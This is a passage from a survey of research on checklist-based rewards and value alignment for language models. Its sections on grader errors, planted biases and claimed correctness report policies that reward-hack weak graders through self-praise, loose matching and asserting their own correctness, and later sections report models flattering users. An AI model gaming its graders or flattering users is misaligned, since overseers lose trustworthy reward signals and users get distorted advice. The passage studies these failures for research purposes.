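| Suggests seeing a doctor if the problem lasts | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the usual dose | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids promising that it will work | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
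| Reward | | 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67 | 0.3 / 3.9 = 0.08 |

A checklist reward is still a weighted sum of separate scores, and a developer can still see which items a reply failed. But the developer doesn't have to train a scorer for each value, because a general language model can grade any criterion written in plain words. Yes-or-no marks also share a scale, so an item can't dominate the total just because its scores range widely, as a Bradley-Terry score can. The drawback is that the items differ from prompt to prompt (a warning about sedatives matters for one question and not the next), so the marks don't form an honesty or safety score that a developer could track across prompts or hold at a target.

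Criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of generic ones, which left out what particular questions required. In the best version, the grader read the whole checklist and gave the reply one rating from 1 to 10, rather than adding up marks for each criterion. In a test on 1,000 medical conversations, the policy trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one whose grader had no checklist. Giving that grader a reference answer instead of a checklist raised the score to 31.7%, while using a checklist written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Checklists and reference answers were therefore about equally useful alone and more useful together.

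*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with ArmoRM. One model wrote replies of varying quality to each instruction, and another listed the ways those replies could fail. The resulting checklists were used to choose the better reply in each pair for DPO. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, checklists raised the policy's score from 78.1 to 84.1, only slightly above the 83.5 it reached with ArmoRM. On IFEval, which tests precise format requirements, checklists raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while ArmoRM lowered it to 76.0. A single-score reward model did much better than checklists on a test of general conversation.

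In early experiments for that paper, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added the same item to every checklist, requiring the reply to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

Checklist rewards can fail in three ways. The grader can mark an item as met when it isn't, the list can leave out something that matters, or the scoring formula can give the worse reply a higher reward even when every mark is correct.

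### When the grader is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To check the graders, they had a panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same replies against the same checklists.

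Every 25 training steps, they looked for items that the training grader had newly marked as met since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these items, by weight, that all three panel members reject. For example, if the grader newly credits items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%.

| Training grader | Agreement with panel, medicine | Exploitation rate, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Exploitation rate, science |
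|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 92.1% | 15–21% | 92.1% | 19–28% |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine. With the strong grader, the rate had no upward trend.

The rise is better evidence of hacking than the level. Replies vary by chance between checks, so some new credits are old grading errors that happen to reappear rather than tricks the policy has just learned. The panel can also be wrong. Measured against medical experts' judgements, the strong grader had an F1 score of 80.2 and the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, so the grader may have been right in some cases the panel rejected.

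HealthBench, a separate benchmark that uses checklists written by physicians, supports the main result. The weak-grader policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The strong-grader policy reached 0.319 and stayed near that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited items into three types (the examples here are illustrative):

| Failure | Share | Example |
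|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The item asks for three symptoms and the reply lists two |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The item asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the reply gives only the recommendation |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The item asks for a specific claim about blood plasma in pregnancy, and the reply discusses blood volume in general |

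The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound items into single requirements might prevent many errors of the first type, though the experiments did not test this.

Checking every item with three expensive models is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that could be measured from the policy alone. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt, sampled replies, and measured how much less probable those replies were under the policy without the checklist. This gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the checklist without seeing it. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in that score. Training with the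 weak grader also achieved little compared with putting the checklist in the prompt, which gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score that the weak-grader policy reached without the checklist.

A policy can also earn credit from the grader by claiming that its replies are correct, as happened in *OPD Before RL* (2026). When the researchers told the grader to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each item, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

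### Which biases a policy finds first

Real graders have many biases, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases in the reward. They added 0.5 to an ordinary checklist score if a second grader found a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They dated the start of hacking to the step where the total had diverged from the checklist score and the feature had become common among high-scoring replies.

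They also measured whether the feature correlated with good replies during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in a good reply by the odds of finding it in a poor one. If 20% of good replies and 32% of poor ones praise themselves, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.32/0.68), or about 0.53.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
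|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy took longer to find a bias when the feature was more strongly associated with poor replies. Wang and colleagues explain that training for good replies reinforces features common in them and suppresses features common in bad ones. But the biases found early have ratios close to 1, which means almost no association with quality, so the clearest result is that the policy found self-praise late. With only six runs, other causes are possible, including how often each feature appeared at the start. Two other combinations, blessings in instruction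 following and a fixed format in medical advice, produced no hacking, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features by chance.

A bias that started late could still do a lot of damage. On HealthBench, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the policy trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the untrained model. Once the policy had found a bias, the bias spread more slowly if the feature was harder to produce. The fixed format spread most slowly, and the untrained model could produce it on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

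### When the checklist leaves something out

Better grading did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader with the original model. When the judges used the checklists, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklists, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show why:

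| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Items that rewarded a reply for including certain content carried 90.2% of the checklists' weight, while items that required the reply to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of safety disclaimers that the policy supplied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, and its replies became almost three times as long. The policy also made more false claims, as expected given that it made more claims of every kind.

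But the judges without checklists were not neutral. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a short, accurate reply above a longer one with several mistakes. This probably increased the original model's lead, although the lower factual ratings are a drawback under any instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues also caution that they found a correlation between the type of checklist item and the loss of quality, but did not change the checklists to test the cause.

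Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tried to find gaps in checklists before using them for training. In one of their examples, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and a checklist that covers only the capital gives it full marks. In their system, one model writes replies that meet every item but are still bad. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the checklist until the reply fails, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. Scoring with the repaired checklists identified the better of two replies 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for checklists written in one step. Policies trained on the repaired checklists did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can only close gaps that the attacking model finds, and a policy in training may find others.

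### When minor items buy back the decisive one

Even a complete and correctly graded checklist can reward the wrong reply if the items are simply added. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the checklist has six items in two groups. (The items and weights are invented.)

| Item | Group | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care | Urgency | 8 | Met | Not met |
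| Lists warning signs | Urgency | 6 | Met | Met |
| Takes the baby's age into account | Urgency | 6 | Met | Met |
| Recommends fluids | Home care | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | Home care | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends light clothing | Home care | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Reward from a sum | | | 20/32 = 0.63 | 24/32 = 0.75 |
| Reward if a whole group must hold | | | 20/32 = 0.63 | 12/32 = 0.38 |

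Under the sum, the long reply loses 8 points for omitting the decisive advice but gains 12 for home care. Under the grouped rule, it earns nothing for urgency until it meets all three urgency items, so adding the missing advice would raise its reward by 0.63, compared with 0.25 under the sum.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this explanation by keeping the items' wording fixed and changing only how the reward combines them. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical checklists. They measured coverage, its score on HealthBench's detailed checklists, and appropriateness, its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. A language model graded both.

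| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter replies | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum of the checklist items raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Grouping the same items recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. The proposed method also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which withholds the group's credit if, for example, the reply delays urgent care. The model trained this way answered the same message in 5,277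 characters and met both criteria.

Neither heavier weights nor shorter replies made much difference. Before training, the researchers had found a reason in the reward itself. When they edited the original model's replies to name a relevant item without discussing it, the summed score rose by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, less than a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the items were grouped, naming one without discussing it did not raise the score.

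A single overall rating based on the whole list did as well as the elaborate grouping, which matches what Gunjal and colleagues had found. A checklist seems to help a grader notice what matters even when the reward is not a sum of separate marks.

No reward in the table restored the original model's appropriateness. The grouped rule still adds the groups together, so adding all the home care to the short reply about the fever could raise its reward from 0.63 to 1. The policy trained on rewritten groups gave replies more than three times as long as the original model's. Fine-tuning on example answers, each the best of six by checklist score, scored better on both measures, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and coverage about level with the grouped method. But it lowered accuracy on a medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%.

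Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to missing criteria, and the later experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. When every checklist included an added item requiring the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. Combining that item with the rewritten groups gave a score of 43.1. However, the new item covers nearly the same qualities as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected.

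The size of the effect depends on the judge and the subject. When the judge came from the same family as the training grader, the measured loss under the sum was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. On a common measure of appropriateness for four subjects, training on the sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original items or rewriting them one by one recovered at most 3.2 points, while grouping and rewriting together recovered 7.5.

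### Scoring a random part of the checklist

A fixed checklist rewards the same shortcut at every training step. If many checklists include "well-organized" as a criterion, a policy can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the items at each step. They scored all replies to a prompt against the same shortened list, so GRPO could still compare them.

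Randomly dropping checklist items doesn't change which replies lead on average, but it makes a lead that depends on few items less reliable. Suppose reply A leads reply C by one item of weight 4, and reply B leads C by four items of weight 1. If each item has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. A's lead is always 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while B's usually falls in between, with a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one item therefore gets a noisier reward than a general improvement that satisfies several. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

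They trained policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score replies to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows its average scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
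| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced wrongly credited items in every setting and barely changed the reward on the full checklist. Removing 60% of the items, however, gave a slightly lower score than no dropout in the one setting tested. Putting more weight on the items that best distinguished the replies also did worse than leaving the reward unchanged, perhaps because those were the items the policy was learning to game.

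Near-duplicate items weaken dropout, because dropping each item independently with 50% probability removes both items in a pair only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results for every size and subject by grouping items with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit.

Dropout mainly helps by protecting against training for too long. The best scores during training were similar with and without it, and all the 8B science runs declined after about step 200. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4 later, so stopping at the peak would have helped more. But finding the peak required a judge that costs about 20 times as much as the training grader. Dropout needs no extra grading, though it can't add criteria missing from the checklist.

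## 2025–2026: Side effects on other values, and whose values to aim at

Training on a checklist may damage qualities the checklist omits, and a reward for one Schwartz value likewise omits the other nine. Schwartz's circular model predicts that raising one value will also raise its neighbours and lower the values opposite it. Chen and Shen (2026) measured such side effects in *Value Alignment Tax* by comparing a model's judgements before and after an intervention.

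### How to measure a side effect

They used GPT-4o-mini to write 264 short scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics such as work and religion. They split Schwartz's ten values into 56 narrower ones. For every scene and every narrow value, GPT-4o-mini wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, making 29,568 items in total. In a breakfast scene, for example, pouring plenty of maple syrup on the pancakes expresses hedonism.

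The tested model rates each action from 1 to 5. Chen and Shen convert the rating to a scale from −1 to 1 and reverse its sign if the action suppresses the value, so rejecting such an action counts as support. Averaging gives a score for each of the ten values. The gain is the change in the target's average score, and the gain-normalized deviation of any value is

average change in that value / size of the gain

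Here are two invented interventions that both aim to raise security:

| | Security | Conformity | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change under the first | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Deviation | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Change under the second | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The second intervention moves conformity less than the first does, but it moves conformity as much as it moves security itself. The ratio of drift to gain becomes unstable when the gain is close to zero. One measured gain was only 0.02, so a drift of 0.01 in another value gives a ratio of 0.5.

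Averages can't show whether two values move together from item to item, so Chen and Shen also compute a coupling score. They take the rank correlation between the changes in each pair of values, arrange the results in a ten-by-ten matrix R, and calculate

coupling = √(sum of the squares of all entries in R) / √10

Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the diagonal of R contains ten ones, and the formula as printed can't give less than 1. The reported scores are around 0.1, so the calculation must have left out the diagonal, as the paper's heat maps do. If it otherwise followed the printed formula, a score of 0.12 means that correlations between different values were weak, typically about 0.04 and never above 0.27.

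The coupling score would also miss an intervention that raised all ten values by the same amount on every item, because there would be no variation to correlate. A developer therefore needs both measures.

*Steering Geometry* (2026) adds a caution about reading such changes as evidence for Schwartz's circle. It describes a test of 380 ordered pairs of values, in which researchers steer a model towards one value and measure the effect on another. Steering towards some values affects all the others, and some values are easy to improve whatever the target. Researchers have to remove both effects from the data before treating a rise in a neighbouring value as evidence for the theory.

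### Equal gains with unequal side effects

Chen and Shen first steered four models by putting two, four or eight example decisions in the prompt. They evidently count movement in the requested direction as a positive gain, including when the aim was to suppress a value. The table gives some of their results:

| Model and aim | Examples | Gain | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, raise security | 2 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
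| GPT-4o-mini, raise security | 2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, suppress hedonism | 8 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, suppress stimulation | 4 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, raise universalism | 2 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini, raise universalism | 4 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The first two rows have nearly the same gain but different coupling, which illustrates Chen and Shen's main point that a developer who checked only the target would miss such a difference. However, the two rows come from different models, and within one model most differences in coupling are about as large as the margin of error. Across the 48 main prompting results, coupling stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 while the gain ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, so coupling may depend more on the model, or on the measurement, than on how far the target moved.

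GPT-4o-mini moved the wrong way on stimulation with two, four and eight examples. On universalism, the direction depended on how many examples it saw.

For Qwen3 4B they also compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, with DPO. These are averages over checkpoints saved during training:

| Target | Gain, fine-tuning | Gain, DPO | Coupling, fine-tuning | Coupling, DPO |
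|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress power | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Raise security | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Suppress stimulation | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Suppress hedonism | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Chen and Shen conclude that DPO's gains come with more coupling. The averages support this for power and security but not for the other two targets. Both methods lowered security when they were meant to raise it.

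In one of their examples, set at a crowded health fair, a model first offered to guide families and watch their children. After being steered against power, it answered, "I avoid stepping in or directing others". Guiding people involves a little authority, so steering against power had the side effect of making the model less helpful.

None of these interventions used a per-value reward model, so the figures can't be used to predict how far a reward for benevolence would move power or tradition. They do show that a model's score on the targeted value is poor evidence about its other values. A reward for one value doesn't penalize changes in the other nine, whereas a full target vector like BaseAlign's penalizes drift in any value, to the extent its evaluator can detect it. A developer who already has ten scorers can measure the drift without building a new test, although overlapping scorers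 will show some drift that isn't real.

### Training on survey answers

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried to keep the other values unchanged during training. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and asked three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to rate each statement from 1 to 6. Then they fine-tuned each model on its own answers, but with the rating of every statement about the target value changed to 1.

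On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points. Ratings of the other values changed by an average of 0.31 points for Falcon3, 0.56 for Llama 3.1 and 0.18 for Qwen3. These average changes were between 7% and 23% of the drop in the target. Training a version on the target's statements alone would show how much of this stability came from including the other values' statements.

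A lower rating is only useful if behaviour changes too. Nie and colleagues tested whether it does on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a friend a large loan. Someone who cares about security should side with the writer, and someone who doesn't should side with the friend. They measured how much probability moved towards siding with the friend after training against security. Moving 10 percentage points from one verdict to the other counts as a gain of 20%.

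The average gain across seven values was 5.1% for Falcon3, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 and 18.5% for Qwen3. DPO on the same statements produced changes between −3.6% and 1.1%. GPT-4o had assigned the values and verdicts, and two annotators who checked 290 posts found its assignments mostly reasonable.

Conformity was the exception. Its ratings fell as intended, but on the Reddit posts all three models moved slightly the wrong way. Nie and colleagues noticed that 74.5% of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "maintain", while the statements for most other values used action verbs. When they rewrote the conformity statements around actions, the gain turned positive for every model (2.0% to 3.6%). The reverse rewrite hurt values that had worked before, with universalism on Qwen3 falling from 14.6% to −11.8%. The wording of the examples affected behaviour as much as the choice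 of value did, which matters to anyone writing examples for a value scorer.

### A target for each person

So far the developer has chosen the target values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) takes them from the user instead. The user fills in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which scores each of Schwartz's 19 refined values relative to the user's own average. When the user asks a question, a language model rates each value's relevance to it as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each value's relevance by the user's score for that value and picks the two values with the highest products.

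Suppose someone asks whether to take a better job far away from ageing parents (the numbers are invented, and the table lists only five values):

| Value | User's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Self-direction | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Hedonism | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

Benevolence and self-direction guide the reply. Hedonism is the user's top value, but the question doesn't involve it. The prompt also tells the model to give less weight to tradition, which is relevant but unimportant to this user. Taken literally, the formula has a flaw. If only one relevant value had a positive score, an irrelevant value would take second place, because its score of 0 is higher than a negative score.

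Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two values because adding more diluted each one and made the text less coherent. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports a similar limit. When the researchers steered five values at once, the one with the strongest setting dominated the output, and the values they tried to push down mostly weakened without reversing.

The selected values can go into the prompt or change the model itself. To change the model, Poole and Jahanbakhsh either added a direction for each value to its internal activations (activation steering) or trained a small DPO adapter for each value and combined the two relevant to the question. Combining adapters resembles weight interpolation, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that opposed values may partly cancel. None of these methods uses a reward model.

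The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on scenarios that each set two values against each other, using 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. A language model rated the values in each reply. The researchers measured how well replies matched a user's profile by the rank correlation between those ratings and the profile, over the relevant values only. A second model rated the replies' logic from 1 to 5.

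| What guides the reply | Match | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values in the prompt, with activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values in the prompt, with DPO adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Selecting two values worked better than supplying all 19, and it reduced logic less. The prompt version also included instructions on what to play down, so the improvement may not be due to selection alone. Users who put power, status or achievement first got the poorest matches, probably because these priorities conflict with the model's cautious and helpful defaults.

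Human readers saw a much smaller effect. Fifty-one people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Selecting values in the prompt raised the ratings of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62, while other relevant values stayed at about 4.0 and irrelevant ones at 3.2. This is a real gain with no visible side effects, but it is hard to reconcile with a match that nearly tripled. The readers' ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.48. In a separate study, people rated the logic of the DPO version at 3.88, close to the unsteered model's 4.10, so the automatic judge had probably scored it too low.

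The evaluation measures whether a reply fits the profile, not whether such advice serves people better, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately did not ask users which replies they liked. A questionnaire records how important a value is in someone's life, which isn't the same as how much of it they want in a reply. Rank correlation avoids this problem because it compares only the order of the values, but a reward based on distance from a profile, as in BaseAlign, would require converting one scale into the other.

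Prompting a model to express certain values can also have side effects beyond those values. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found that models express prompted values partly through different internal features from those they use for values learned in training. The features specific to prompting made models follow instructions more readily in general, even in jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). *VISA* (2026) instead keeps the main model frozen and trains a small second model to rewrite its replies towards the chosen values.

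### When the user pulls the other way

An assistant has to keep to its value profile throughout a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant steered towards one value and a simulated user who pushed for the same value or its opposite. They used two pairs of opposed values, self-direction against security and universalism against power, with five scenarios for each. To track the assistant's values, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and subtracted its score for one value in each pair from its score for the other.

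Without steering, all three assistants favoured self-direction and universalism. When the assistant and user promoted opposing values, the value the model already favoured stayed ahead in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side was promoting it. This count understates the effect of steering. For example, if a push towards security cut self-direction's lead from 1.0 to 0.3, the case would still count for self-direction.

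The effect of the instructions often faded after the early turns. When a prompt told Qwen3 14B to favour self-direction while the user argued for security, self-direction led by 2.10 on the first turn but by only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn on. The user's opening message was the same in every condition, so the first turn came before any real pressure. The failure was clearer when Llama 3.1 8B and its user both had instructions to promote power. The model moved towards power for three or four turns, then drifted back to favouring universalism by the seventh.

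Activation steering kept the model's values in the intended direction more reliably but could make the text incoherent. When it pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards security, coherence fell from about 93 out of 100 to 28, and the model repeated itself until it reached its length limit. The probe is only moderately accurate (its scores correlate with the labels at about 0.65), and real users may argue differently from a language model. Despite these limits, the results give reason to doubt that a prompted profile, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored only on single replies, would last through a long conversation.

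### One target or many

The case for individual targets starts from the fact that people disagree about how to settle conflicts between values, while a single target settles them the same way for everyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept a common standard for questions with agreed answers, but they found such conflicts in 25% of the requests for personal advice in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

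Existing models also represent a narrow range of values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Many models also gave less varied answers than the people of any country, but this is weaker evidence because it compares one model's repeated answers with those of many different people.

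*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a finding that prolonged use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. The paper attributes this to training on pooled preferences, but a deliberate policy of neutrality on such questions could have the same effect.

Critics worry most about flattery. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, covers models that take the user's side in a moral dilemma regardless of the circumstances. A value profile doesn't require this. If someone values security but wants to quit a steady job, a model following their profile should tell them about the risks. But a system could easily go from arguing within a person's values to approving of what the person has done, and the match score would not show this.

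Aiming at the same values for every user does not protect against flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. In the experiments by Liscio and colleagues, assistants given no instructions about values moved towards whichever value the user promoted.

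The second fear is that personalization narrows the views users encounter. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that personalized models increase selective exposure, the habit of seeking out information that agrees with one's views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes research on AI search in which even a model designed to be neutral had this effect, so part of it comes from the conversational format. These findings concern opinions and information searches, so they bear only indirectly on value profiles. Liscio and colleagues give a reason for an assistant to depart from the user's values at times, citing earlier research which found that hearing the other side's reasons can soften people's views of their opponents.

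The evidence on stereotyping favours individual profiles over group ones. Telling the model a user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity improved the match by only 0.002, so group labels risked stereotyping users for almost no benefit. The risk could return if a company inferred profiles from behaviour to spare users a 57-item questionnaire.

However, individual profiles make manipulation easier. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) warns that personalized models are more persuasive than generic ones, and recommends telling users when a reply is personalized and offering them a version that isn't. Poole and Jahanbakhsh agree that someone could use their method to influence a user, and that no change to the method can prevent this. They consider using a profile acceptable only if the user consents and can withdraw that consent.
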